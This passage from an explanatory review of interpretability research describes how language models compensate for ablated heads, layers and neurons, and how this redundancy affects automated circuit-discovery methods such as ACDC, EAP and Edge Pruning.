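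Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on single layers. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer write more strongly in the opposite direction, while removing the output made the next layer write in the direction of the missing vector, most clearly in the earlier layers. This resembles the compensation in Chinchilla, though they compared whole vectors rather than contributions to one token, and found the pattern mainly in the first two-thirds of each model. Their results make it more plausible that much of what looks like repair occurs because layers routinely cancel part of the output of earlier layers, and have less to cancel when some of that output is removed.

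The toy model also makes repair more switch-like than the evidence requires. Its repairing function is off when $x = u$ and fully on otherwise. The straight line $f = u - x$ matches that function at both $x = u$ and $x = 0$, so a single ablation to zero cannot distinguish them.

Ahmad and colleagues, whose results in GPT-2 small favoured a linear response to gradual weakening of the name movers, ran a similar test in four models of seven to nine billion parameters. The models had to judge factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually changed these neurons from their value for a true statement to their value for a false one, or the reverse, and measured the response of 81 later directions, most of them single neurons. Of these directions, 68 had a reliably nonzero slope, with 52 opposing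 the signal and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the response at two settings in between with a median error of 9% of the response's range.

The 81 directions are not a random sample, because Ahmad and colleagues chose them for promoting or suppressing words such as "true" or "lie". Each of the opposing directions they examined in detail worked against the right verdict in the intact model, did so less as the signal weakened, and supported the right verdict once the disturbance was large enough. The same component can therefore seem to erase the signal after a mild intervention but act as a backup after a severe one.

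### Dropout, natural dropout and other explanations

In 2022, Wang and colleagues had reason to suspect that dropout led to backup heads. A model that relied on a single head to copy names would often lose that head's signal when trained with dropout, so a second head that could also copy names would be useful. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) report in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that OpenAI trained GPT-2 with a dropout rate of 0.1, but that developers of large models have mostly stopped using dropout.

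The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, including the variant that skips whole layers, and it compensated anyway. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the dropout hypothesis. It does show that dropout is not necessary for self-repair. Rushing and Nanda's finding of self-repair in Llama-7B also supports this, since Llama's developers report no dropout either. Neither result rules out that dropout helped produce the particular backups in GPT-2 small.

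Settling that would require training the same model with and without dropout and comparing how well each compensates. Liu and colleagues trained such models at several dropout rates, but they measured ability, not self-repair, and found that the models without dropout did better. They also found that facts were slightly easier to overwrite in BERT models trained without dropout, and they suggest that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact. The difference in editing success was under one percentage point, so this is weak evidence for a link between dropout and redundancy. Patrawala and colleagues found no mutual correction between layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and they tentatively link its absence to dropout. Dropout might therefore encourage spare copies while discouraging erasure, but nobody has tested this.

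The Hydra effect is puzzling in a model trained without dropout, because it protects against damage that never occurs in normal use and apparently takes up parameters that could do something else. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the effect helps during training. If gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, occasionally breaks a component, this acts as a kind of "natural dropout", and the network benefits from being able to compensate. They call this a conjecture and offer no experiment to support it.

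Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, look for an explanation in the training data instead. Different passages of a text often carry separate evidence about the same underlying thing, such as the text's subject. They argue that parts of a model specialize in different pieces of this evidence and that each extra piece adds less than the last, so losing one part matters little. In their experiments, models trained on an artificial language with hierarchical structure showed the Hydra effect, as did OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural text, but a model trained on simple statistics of word sequences did not.

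Their theory is less convincing than the experiment. Its assumptions imply that ablating one of the specialized parts does not lower the average score of the right token at all, but Chinchilla recovered only 70% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda discuss a simpler possibility, that the residual stream holds a provisional answer and each layer reduces whatever error remains in it. A later layer would then correct more when an earlier one had corrected less, and robustness to ablation would be a side effect.

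### What this means for pruning

Whatever its cause, compensation is a problem for any method that finds a circuit by removing the parts with the smallest total effect. Suppose layer X adds 2 to the right token's logit, and later layers make up 70% of the loss when X is ablated. Layer Y adds 0.8, and nothing makes up for its loss. X contributes more in the intact model, but ablating X lowers the logit by 0.6 and ablating Y lowers it by 0.8, so the search removes X first. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes that this kind of importance score describes a network that has already partly repaired itself.

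The effect on the circuit depends on how the model compensated for losing X. If a backup replaced X, the backup is now important and the search will tend to keep it, so the circuit contains the backup instead of the primary component. If weaker erasure offset the loss of X, the eraser has little left to erase and the search will probably remove it too. The circuit then lacks two components that were both active in the intact model.

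McGrath and colleagues think automated ablation can still work, because compensation below 100% leaves some signal. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large proportional error seldom changes which ones a search keeps. They expect mistakes mainly among borderline components and where repair is complete.

The Chinchilla results cannot show how large these mistakes are for a real circuit. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers at one token position and never ran a circuit on its own, so they measured neither the number of backup heads nor the size of a circuit. When attention layer 20 increased its contribution, the increase could have come from one head or from many. They also did not determine whether the same heads compensate on different prompts.

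## Single heads on ordinary text: four ways a loss is offset

The Chinchilla experiments removed whole layers while the model completed short factual statements. Rushing and Nanda tested whether later components also compensate for the loss of a single attention head on ordinary text. They ablated heads one at a time while running models on text from The Pile, a large collection that includes web pages, books and code. They found self-repair across model families and sizes, and a good part of it did not come from backup heads.

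Research on the IOI task had already found that backup heads take over an ablated head's job and that heads that normally suppress the answer suppress it less. Rushing and Nanda added two more mechanisms: the final normalization amplifies whatever is left after an ablation, and a few MLP neurons erase less than before. Stating a circuit's size requires distinguishing these four mechanisms, because only some of them involve parts that the circuit would otherwise leave out.

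### Measuring the repair of a single head

Rushing and Nanda follow the logit of the token that actually comes next in the text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in that logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. They use resample ablation, and since the replacement comes from unrelated text, its direct effect is close to zero. The head's direct effect has therefore changed by about −0.5, and the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

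Measured repair is a net figure. Later components that relied on the head may do worse without it, which lowers the figure. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. A measured repair of zero could therefore combine a loss of 0.3 from breakage with a gain of 0.3 from compensation. The measure is also not very informative about heads that work by feeding other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, because they have little direct effect to repair.

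The main test used Pythia-1B, one of a family of open models trained on The Pile. The researchers ablated each of its heads in turn over a million tokens and averaged the results. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. Even heads in the last layer showed repair. This was odd because the attention and MLP parts of a layer in Pythia-1B run side by side, so no later head or neuron could compensate for them.

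Most heads matter for only a small share of tokens, so an average over all text consists mostly of cases where the head was doing nothing. Rushing and Nanda therefore also examined each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers were repaired there too, but only partly, and the amount varied widely between heads. A rule such as "late heads recover 70%" therefore doesn't fit these results, though it would have roughly fitted the middle layers of Chinchilla.

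The results for individual tokens are even messier. Rushing and Nanda compared direct effect and loss on 5,000 tokens for four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. The same head could be barely repaired on one token and over-repaired on another, so that the model did better without it. Head 20.14 often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect did not predict how much the logit fell. Rushing and Nanda had expected cleaner results from single heads than from whole layers, but did not find them. Researchers therefore cannot correct an ablation score for self-repair by multiplying it by a constant.

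To find out where the repair came from, they split it into three parts:

$$\text{self-repair} = \sum_{h} \Delta\text{DE}_h + \sum_{m} \Delta\text{DE}_m + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{norm}} .$$

The sums run over the later heads $h$ and the later MLP layers $m$. The last term is the remainder, which the researchers attribute to the final normalization. A later head can raise the first sum by promoting the correct token more or by opposing it less.

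### Heads that take over and heads that stop suppressing

In 2022 it was unclear why GPT-2 small has heads that lower the logit of the correct answer, as the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 do in the IOI circuit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues worked out in *Copy Suppression* (2023) what head 10.7 does on text in general, and this also explains its part in self-repair.

Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the model tend to predict words that have already appeared, so they predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head is useful on the whole because naive copying is often wrong. It harms performance on IOI sentences only because copying a name is correct there.

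McDougall and colleagues checked this description against the head's weights. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 96% of the vocabulary, in an idealized test of the head's attention, the head attended most to the token the model was predicting. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

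This suppression contributes to self-repair. On an IOI sentence, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", while 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers it. When the name movers are removed, 10.7 has much less to suppress, so the logit loses what they added but regains much of what 10.7 was subtracting.

To see how much of the repair this explains, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). The share of head $c$ is

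$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum covers all the later heads. The two negative heads together had a share of 39%, so most of the repair by attention heads came from elsewhere, mainly the backups.

When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to it more, whereas backup heads attend to it less. McDougall and colleagues found this pattern in the weights that connect the two groups. Removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it, while the negative heads attend to it less and suppress it less. Both changes raise the logit difference.

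The two kinds of head also respond to different signals. Negative heads depend partly on the direction in the residual stream that represents the right name and raises its logit. When the researchers removed that direction from the change caused by the ablation, most backup heads responded much as before, so backups respond mostly to some other signal that the name has already been copied.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar split in Pythia-410M, for heads that retrieve an answer from the prompt. Ablating these heads fully made the selected backup heads contribute more on average. Cutting only the direct path from the retrieval heads to the later heads left the backups' contribution about the same or slightly lower, though the copy-suppression heads still suppressed less. The backups thus seem to respond to changes in the wider computation, not only to the missing input.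 As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one after another, suppression gradually weakened and was almost gone by the tenth, while the backups' net response grew.

This difference may also explain a disagreement about which kind of head matters more. When Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened two name movers, head 10.7 responded more than three times as strongly as the six reachable backups combined. That is hard to reconcile with a share of 39% for both negative heads. But their intervention moved the name movers' output between its values for two sentences with the names exchanged, so whatever the two outputs shared did not change. If the backups respond mainly to that shared part, the intervention would have had little effect on them, whereas a full ablation removes the shared part. Nobody seems to have tested this, so for now the relative importance of the two mechanisms depends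 on how one disables the name movers.

Backup heads make a circuit larger, but copy suppression doesn't require adding heads, because the negative heads are already active in the intact model. Negative heads are still easy to omit because some methods look only for parts that help.

The two kinds of head overlap, since 11.10 reduces its suppression when the name movers fail but also acts as a backup for 10.7. If 10.7 is ablated, the word it was suppressing remains a strong prediction, so 11.10 suppresses it more. McDougall and colleagues found that this route accounts for up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's error.

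### Rescaling by the final normalization

The puzzling repair in the last layer of Pythia-1B comes from the step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Write $x$ for the final residual stream, $w$ for the direction of the right token, and $S$ and $S'$ for the scale before and after the ablation. The intact logit is $x \cdot w / S$. Ablating a head in the last layer changes the stream by some vector $\Delta H$, and no other component responds. The new logit is then

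$$\frac{(x + \Delta H)\cdot w}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}\right),$$

because $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is $\Delta H \cdot w / S$, measured at the original scale. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula of Rushing and Nanda:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

If the ablation shrinks the stream, $S$ is larger than $S'$ and the first term is positive for any token with a positive logit. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the scale ratio is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the 2% change in scale has repaired nearly two-fifths of the loss.

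The first term depends on the whole logit, not on the head. With the same ratio, ablating a head that contributed only 0.1 would raise the logit by about 0.1. This is one reason repair looks so erratic as a fraction of a head's direct effect, and why weak heads can seem harmful. The effect is smaller for the logit difference used on the IOI task. Because the rescaling multiplies the scores of both names, a ratio of 1.02 would add only 0.07 to a difference of 3.56.

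Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream shrinks because, when a head strongly predicts the right token, other components usually do too. The head's output then points partly in the same direction as the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. Replacing the output with zeros restores none of the lost length. A resampled output restores some of it because it has about the usual length, although it points in an unrelated direction.

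They compared the three kinds of ablation on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the scale ratio was above one 90.66% of the time with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. These percentages measure how often the stream shrank, not by how much. Zeroing the output of another head in the same layer could raise the right token's logit even when that head had been promoting the token. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three kinds of ablation changed the scale by similar amounts.

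Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models, normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They present the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. To calculate it, they kept only the top 2% of tokens for each head and capped each token's value between 0 and 100%, because the raw fractions were too extreme to average. They note that the average could also be 30% if normalization over-repaired the loss on 30% of tokens and did little on the rest.

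Elsewhere the paper gives the same 30% as a share of the self-repair. In the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a repair of 0.3, normalization would supply 0.15 if the 30% is a share of the direct effect and 0.09 if it is a share of the repair. Either way, a substantial part of what ablation studies record as repair may occur without any component doing anything differently.

Rescaling therefore adds no parts to a circuit, but it can still distort the test of one. Ablating everything outside a circuit, especially with zeros, often shrinks the residual stream, and the normalization then amplifies what the circuit writes. A small circuit could look more faithful than the original contributions of its parts justify. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization scale at its value in the intact model.

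### The same problem inside attention

The softmax, which turns an attention head's scores into weights, is also a kind of normalization, because it makes the weights add up to one. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can hide a loss too. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If the first position's score is suppressed, the softmax moves the weight to the second, which holds the same value, so the output is still 1. The output changes only if both scores are suppressed.

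This can be read off the gradient, which many automated methods use as a cheap substitute for ablation. Let $a_j$ be the attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight, and $g_j$ the effect of that weight on the output logit $z$. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

If all the positions that receive attention have the same effect on the output, the differences are zero, and the gradient is nearly zero however much the head matters. Edin and colleagues found cases close to this in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The count depends on cut-offs they chose to get a usable sample.

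Such cases differ from the repair Rushing and Nanda measured by replacing a head's whole output, which removed any redistribution within the head. Here, a search could miss the earlier components that determine where the head attends. If a text mentions Mary twice, a component that directs a head to the first mention can look useless because the head can use the second mention just as well when that component is removed. This involves no backup component, but a search that tests one component at a time will still tend to report a circuit that is too small.

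*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes another form of this effect at the model's output. Once the right token has a probability close to 1, extra support barely raises it, so removing either of two mechanisms that promote the token has little effect on the probabilities. This is a reason to measure logits. The paper also proposes ablating a part both in the full model and in the circuit running alone. If the damage is much greater in the circuit, something outside it was probably doing the same job in the full model. In a toy model that the researchers had deliberately made redundant by randomly dropping attention layers during training, this check revealed many parts that the paper's method had missed.

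### Neurons that erase less

McGrath and colleagues had found that late MLP layers in Chinchilla erase part of what earlier layers write, and erase less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced this to individual neurons. An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so each neuron has its own direct effect.

They first ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the final MLP layer. For each of the tokens on which that layer repaired the most, they looked at the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron typically opposed the right token in the intact run and opposed it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole almost always supported the right token, so its total alone would not show that the repair came from weaker opposition.

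The repair is often concentrated in a few neurons. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, yet on more than 40% of the tokens tested, the top repairing neuron in the final layer made up for at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect. The researchers estimated that about 60% of the neurons in the final layer hardly changed, while the other 40% changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. The repairs of the top neurons can therefore add up to more than the repair of the entire layer. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron was on average an eraser, whereas most of the top repairing neurons in the other three models were.

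Which neurons do the repairing depends on the text. Rushing and Nanda listed the ten strongest repairers for each token after ablating head 10.11. No neuron was in the top ten for more than 16% of the tokens, so at least 63 different neurons must have been listed across all the tokens. They suspect a connection with suppression neurons, each of which lowers the probability of a group of related words.

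Whether this enlarges a circuit depends on what the circuit's nodes are. A circuit made of heads and whole MLP layers stays the same size, because each layer is already a single node. If the nodes are neurons, the circuit would keep growing as it covered more kinds of prompt, since each kind needs a different handful of erasers. A circuit meant to cover a whole dataset would have to include all of them, or it would react to damage differently from the model.

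### Why would a model repair itself?

The repair from normalization follows from the arithmetic and needs no further explanation. Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed that self-repair was intentional, but dropped this view partly because of this result. Ablation puts a model into states that may not occur on any real text, and some apparent repair may be an accidental effect of those states.

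For the rest, they discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer corrects a running guess at the next token. Their account of the backup name movers fits this hypothesis. In that account, the first head that can do a job does it, and its output marks the job as done, so a later head acts only if the first is missing.

Several observations fit this explanation. Researchers can often read a reasonable prediction from the residual stream before the last layer, and models stay fairly accurate without that layer. Rushing and Nanda also added a head's output to the stream that the same head reads. The more of its own output head 21.1 of GPT-2 medium received, the less it contributed, as one would expect if the output contained a "done" signal.

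But other heads responded to their own output by contributing more, and some did both. Rushing and Nanda also observed, without a systematic test, that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. The hypothesis also does not suit computations whose steps must happen in order. The S-inhibition heads, for example, have to act after the model has detected the repeated name and before the name movers read the result, which leaves few later layers where a substitute could do the same work.

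If the hypothesis holds only for jobs that any of several layers can do, backups should be common among the heads that write the answer and rare among earlier heads. All eight backups in the IOI circuit belong to the last step, which fits this prediction, but the evidence is weak because Wang and colleagues searched for backups only in that step.

Rohweder and colleagues, who trace the effect to the training data, put their argument in terms of probabilities. If $z$ is a hidden property of the whole text and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are passages that each depend on it, then

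$$\log p(z \mid x_{1:m}) = \log p(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i(z, x_i) - \log p(x_{1:m}),$$

where $e_i$ is the evidence from passage $i$. The evidence simply adds up, so a model can estimate each term separately. For different parts of the model to specialize in different terms, the theory needs a further assumption, that training on one term barely disturbs the parameters used for another.

Besides the comparison with OLMo-1B, they ran a more controlled test by training small transformers on two artificial languages. In one, the last token of each segment depended on both a hidden state of that segment and a hidden state shared by the whole sequence. The other had the same surface statistics but no shared state. The Hydra effect was stronger in the models trained with the shared state, which supports the claim that the structure of the data matters.

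Diminishing returns alone do not imply the theory's least plausible conclusion, that losing one specialist causes no loss on average. If the score grew with the square root of the number of equal pieces of evidence, going from four pieces to three would lower it from 2 to 1.73. That loss is small compared with what the first piece added, but a small loss is closer to what experiments find than no loss. The theory also has all the specialists active in the intact model, so it explains why a function might be spread over many parts better than it explains heads that do little until others fail.

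Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) cite this account in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* when explaining why repeated searches return different circuits for the same copying task. They add that their results are consistent with several independent pathways in the model but do not demonstrate them.

Training does not always spread a function across more components. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) tracks one task through a model's training, counting the components a greedy search needs to recover 80% of the performance. The count fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at step 143,000. The heads involved also changed. Head 7.4 helped early on and 7.5 was prominent at step 3,000, but by step 32,000 removing either one improved performance, so neither was acting as a backup. Head 7.2 was still helping at the end. However, the count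 does not include spare components, because the search stops once it has enough to reach 80%.

### Does repair change which heads look important?

Rushing and Nanda expect partial repair to do limited harm to circuit discovery as long as a few heads matter far more than the rest, because a researcher needs to know only which heads belong in the circuit, not their exact contributions. Suppose three heads contribute 2, 1 and 0.1 to a logit, and later components repair 70% of the loss for the first two and none for the third. The ablation scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which keeps the heads in the right order. The weakest head would outrank the second only if repair exceeded 90%.

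Heads near the cut-off are less safe, and rescaling makes this worse because it can completely obscure a small contribution. Averages over ordinary text are also a poor guide to any one task. Rushing and Nanda warn that repair can be complete or even excessive on a narrow set of prompts. Most published circuits describe such narrow tasks, and repair was nearly complete on the IOI sentences.

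## Automated circuit discovery: which redundant paths are kept

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small by hand, after a knockout did less damage than they expected. Researchers have since automated much of the search for circuits. Their algorithms look for a small, faithful circuit, but when parts are interchangeable, some algorithms keep one and others keep none. The size of the reported circuit therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the model.

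### Three ways to search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced a greedy search called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it tries to remove the incoming edges one by one. To remove an edge, it gives the receiving component the sender's activation from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the resulting predictions are from the intact model's, using KL divergence. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, the edge stays removed for the rest of the search. Otherwise ACDC puts it back.

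The threshold has a large effect on circuit size. In the 1,377-edge graph of a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, a threshold of 0.005 left 258 edges and a threshold of 0.095 left 34. The order of the tests can matter too. ACDC tests edges from later layers before edges from earlier ones, and on one copying task, reversing the order of the heads within each layer improved the results.

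ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with a gradient estimate and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Let $e$ be the activation that an edge carries and $L$ the model's score on the task. The importance of the edge is then

$$\left|\,(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}\right| ,$$

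the change in the activation multiplied by the sensitivity of the score to a small change. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this number for every edge, and the researcher keeps the $k$ edges with the highest scores.

EAP's estimates of ablation effects are rough, explaining only 27% of the variance in the real effects on the documentation task. EAP still recovered the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. It cannot use KL divergence as its score, because the divergence from the intact model is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so the gradient there is zero for every edge.

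Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learns which edges to keep. It gives the edge from component $j$ to component $i$ a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and component $i$ receives the mixture

$$z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j ,$$

where $y_j$ is the normal activation of $j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ the corrupted one. Training adjusts all the masks together so that the predictions match the model's, while a penalty pushes the number of open edges down. At the end the masks become 0 or 1.

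Bhaskar and colleagues object that ACDC and EAP neglect interactions between edges. This is truer of EAP, since ACDC tests each edge after removing the edges it has already rejected. On IOI sentences from 30 templates, Edge Pruning found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at the same faithfulness. On CodeLlama-13B, it found circuits that matched the model on a logic task using about 0.04% of the model's 3.88 million edges. But a circuit may be smaller at equal faithfulness because the search removed either useless edges or backup ones.

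### An OR gate by hand

The paper that introduced ACDC already contained a test with an OR gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extended it to other gates and to newer algorithms. (They are not the group that found two nearly separate IOI circuits.) In their toy model, heads $A_1$ and $A_2$ each write 1. A later component receives the sum $x$ and outputs

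$$m(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x),$$

which is 1 if at least one head is working and 0 if neither is. In the intact model $x$ is 2 and the output is 1. Ablation sets a head's contribution to 0.

Under noising, ACDC starts with both heads on. Removing $A_1$ lowers the sum to 1 but leaves the output at 1, so ACDC keeps $A_1$ out. Removing $A_2$ as well lowers the output to 0, so ACDC puts $A_2$ back. The resulting circuit contains only $A_2$, but it would contain only $A_1$ if ACDC had tried $A_2$ first.

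EAP gives both heads a score of zero because $m$ is flat at $x = 2$, so a small change in either head has no effect on the output. Ablating one head at a time would also give zero, so the zeros are not due to gradient error. A later variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and the normal state. If both heads rise from 0 to 1 together in the toy model, $m$ has a slope of 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, and each head scores 0.5.

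Suppose the mask on $A_1$ starts at 0.9 and the mask on $A_2$ at 0.8, and the penalty lowers both at the same rate. The output stays at 1 until the masks add up to 1, at 0.55 and 0.45. Lowering them further would make the output worse, so training stops there, and rounding at 0.5 keeps $A_1$ and drops $A_2$. If the starting values were swapped, rounding would keep $A_2$ instead. The real method adds random noise to the masks and pushes them towards 0 or 1, but in tests by Chen and colleagues it also kept one head, and which one depended on the initialization.

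Denoising starts from the corrupted state, with both heads at 0 and an output of 0. Restoring either head alone raises the output to 1, so ACDC counts both as important. EAP also finds both, because $m$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 0$. Edge Pruning must now reproduce the corrupted output of 0 while everything outside the circuit has its normal activations. A head left outside would turn the gate on, so the masks must keep both.

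An AND gate, which needs both inputs, gives the opposite pattern. Noising either input breaks it, while denoising only one does nothing. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, and every method finds both, whether by noising or denoising. The table shows how many of the two inputs each algorithm keeps.

| Algorithm | OR, noising | OR, denoising | AND, noising | AND, denoising | ADDER, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
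| ACDC | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| EAP | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Edge Pruning | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Published searches mostly use noising. They can therefore be expected to report too few of the parts that can replace one another.

An OR gate only approximates a backup head, because both of the gate's inputs are active in the intact model. Suppose instead that a primary head $P$ writes 1, a later backup $B$ writes $1 - P$, and the output is $P + B$. In the intact model, $B$ writes 0. A greedy search that zeroes whole heads and tries $P$ first will discard it, because $B$ then writes 1 and the output stays at 1. The final circuit contains only $B$. If the search tries $B$ first, the final circuit contains only $P$.

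A search over edges, by contrast, keeps the edge from $P$ to the output, whichever edge it tests first. Cutting that edge leaves the edge from $P$ to $B$ intact, so $B$ still receives its normal signal and stays idle, and the output falls to 0. ACDC on edges is thus less exposed to the Hydra effect than a search that removes whole heads, at least for edges that lead straight to the output. It would also leave out the backup, since $B$ contributes nothing while idle.

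### Counting edges in a small circuit

Chen and colleagues use a toy circuit with one gate of each kind to show how the criteria affect size. Component $B_1$ needs both $A_1$ and $A_2$, component $B_2$ needs $A_3$ or $A_4$, and $C$ adds $B_1$ and $B_2$ and feeds the output. The circuit has six edges, two into each gate, not counting the link from $C$ to the output.

A faithful circuit must do the task when it runs alone, so it needs both AND edges and both ADDER edges but only one OR edge, five in total. The researchers test completeness by removing the circuit from the model and checking that the task fails, rather than by using the 2022 criterion. To pass this test, a circuit needs both OR edges, since the model could otherwise use the one left behind, but only one AND edge, since losing one input breaks the gate.

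| Requirement | AND edges | OR edges | ADDER edges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest faithful circuit | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Smallest complete circuit (removal test) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Smallest circuit that is both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The second row depends on a simplification, because Chen and colleagues analyse each gate as if it fed the output directly. In the stacked circuit, removing just the two edges into $C$ reduces $C$ to zero, so the removal test, taken literally, would accept a circuit of two edges. That circuit fails the 2022 definition because it cannot do the task alone, and only the full set of six edges passes.

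The OR gates are also why there can be many smallest circuits. A model with ten separate two-input OR gates has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally small faithful circuits, each missing ten edges that a complete circuit would contain.

Redundancy can make a reported circuit smaller or larger. If five heads all do the same job in the intact model and any one of them is enough, a greedy search under noising keeps only one, and gradient scores may identify none. If one head does the job in the intact model and four others take over only when it is ablated, a search for a complete circuit returns all five.

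### Noising and denoising combined

Chen and colleagues compared the usual noising searches on GPT-2 small with searches that combine noising and denoising. The combined ACDC adds the effects of noising and denoising an edge and compares the sum with the threshold. The combined EAP adds the two gradient scores. For Edge Pruning, the researchers trained separate masks for noising and denoising and averaged them, because the two goals interfered with each other when trained together.

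They used three tasks: IOI, continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and choosing "themselves" over "herself" after "Many girls insulted". For each task and algorithm, they compared circuits of equal size, at six sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges.

Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising, so the combined circuits were more complete by this test. The difference was largest for EAP, as expected from the toy gate, where EAP under noising misses both inputs.

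On average, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and circuits from denoising alone were less faithful. EAP was again an exception, as its combined circuits were clearly more faithful than its noising circuits. This also fits the toy gate, because a faithful circuit needs one input of every OR gate and EAP under noising may not find even one.

The researchers also repeated each search 30 times with different random seeds and computed the Hamming distance between pairs of circuits, which is the number of edges that appear in only one of the two. For IOI, they report how much smaller the average distance was for the combined search.

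| Edges in circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 500 | 14.7 | 1.8 | 44.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Repeated runs thus agreed more when the search used both directions. The other two tasks gave similar numbers. These are reductions in distance, so the share of the disagreement that disappeared can't be calculated from them. Much of the growth in randomness with circuit size comes from having more edges on which runs can differ. Per 100 edges, the reduction for ACDC falls from 3.4 to 2.5 as circuits grow, and for Edge Pruning it rises only from 8.4 to 10.2. Chen and colleagues attribute the growth to larger circuits having more OR gates.

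The Edge Pruning result could also arise because averaging two separately trained masks tends to cancel random differences, whether or not the model has OR gates. A fair control would average two noising masks. The ACDC result is more convincing because the combined version of ACDC is still a single search.

Agreement between runs is also a poor sign of completeness by itself, because an algorithm that always misses the same redundant edges will give consistent but incomplete circuits. Of the three algorithms, EAP had the least randomness and, under noising, the largest shortfall in completeness.

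Makou and colleagues extracted and compared 75 ACDC circuits from five Pythia models, using a task that requires copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the tokens were and ran each condition three times. The circuits differed in structure but worked about equally well on one another's inputs. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by circuits from most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

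They recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which is a sensible way to find a stable core but can miss backups. If an OR gate has three inputs and each of three runs keeps a different one, each input appears in only one run, so the majority rule discards all three. The shared core's high score suggests that this seldom happened in their circuits. Most of the edges that varied between runs were probably not the only link to something the task needed.

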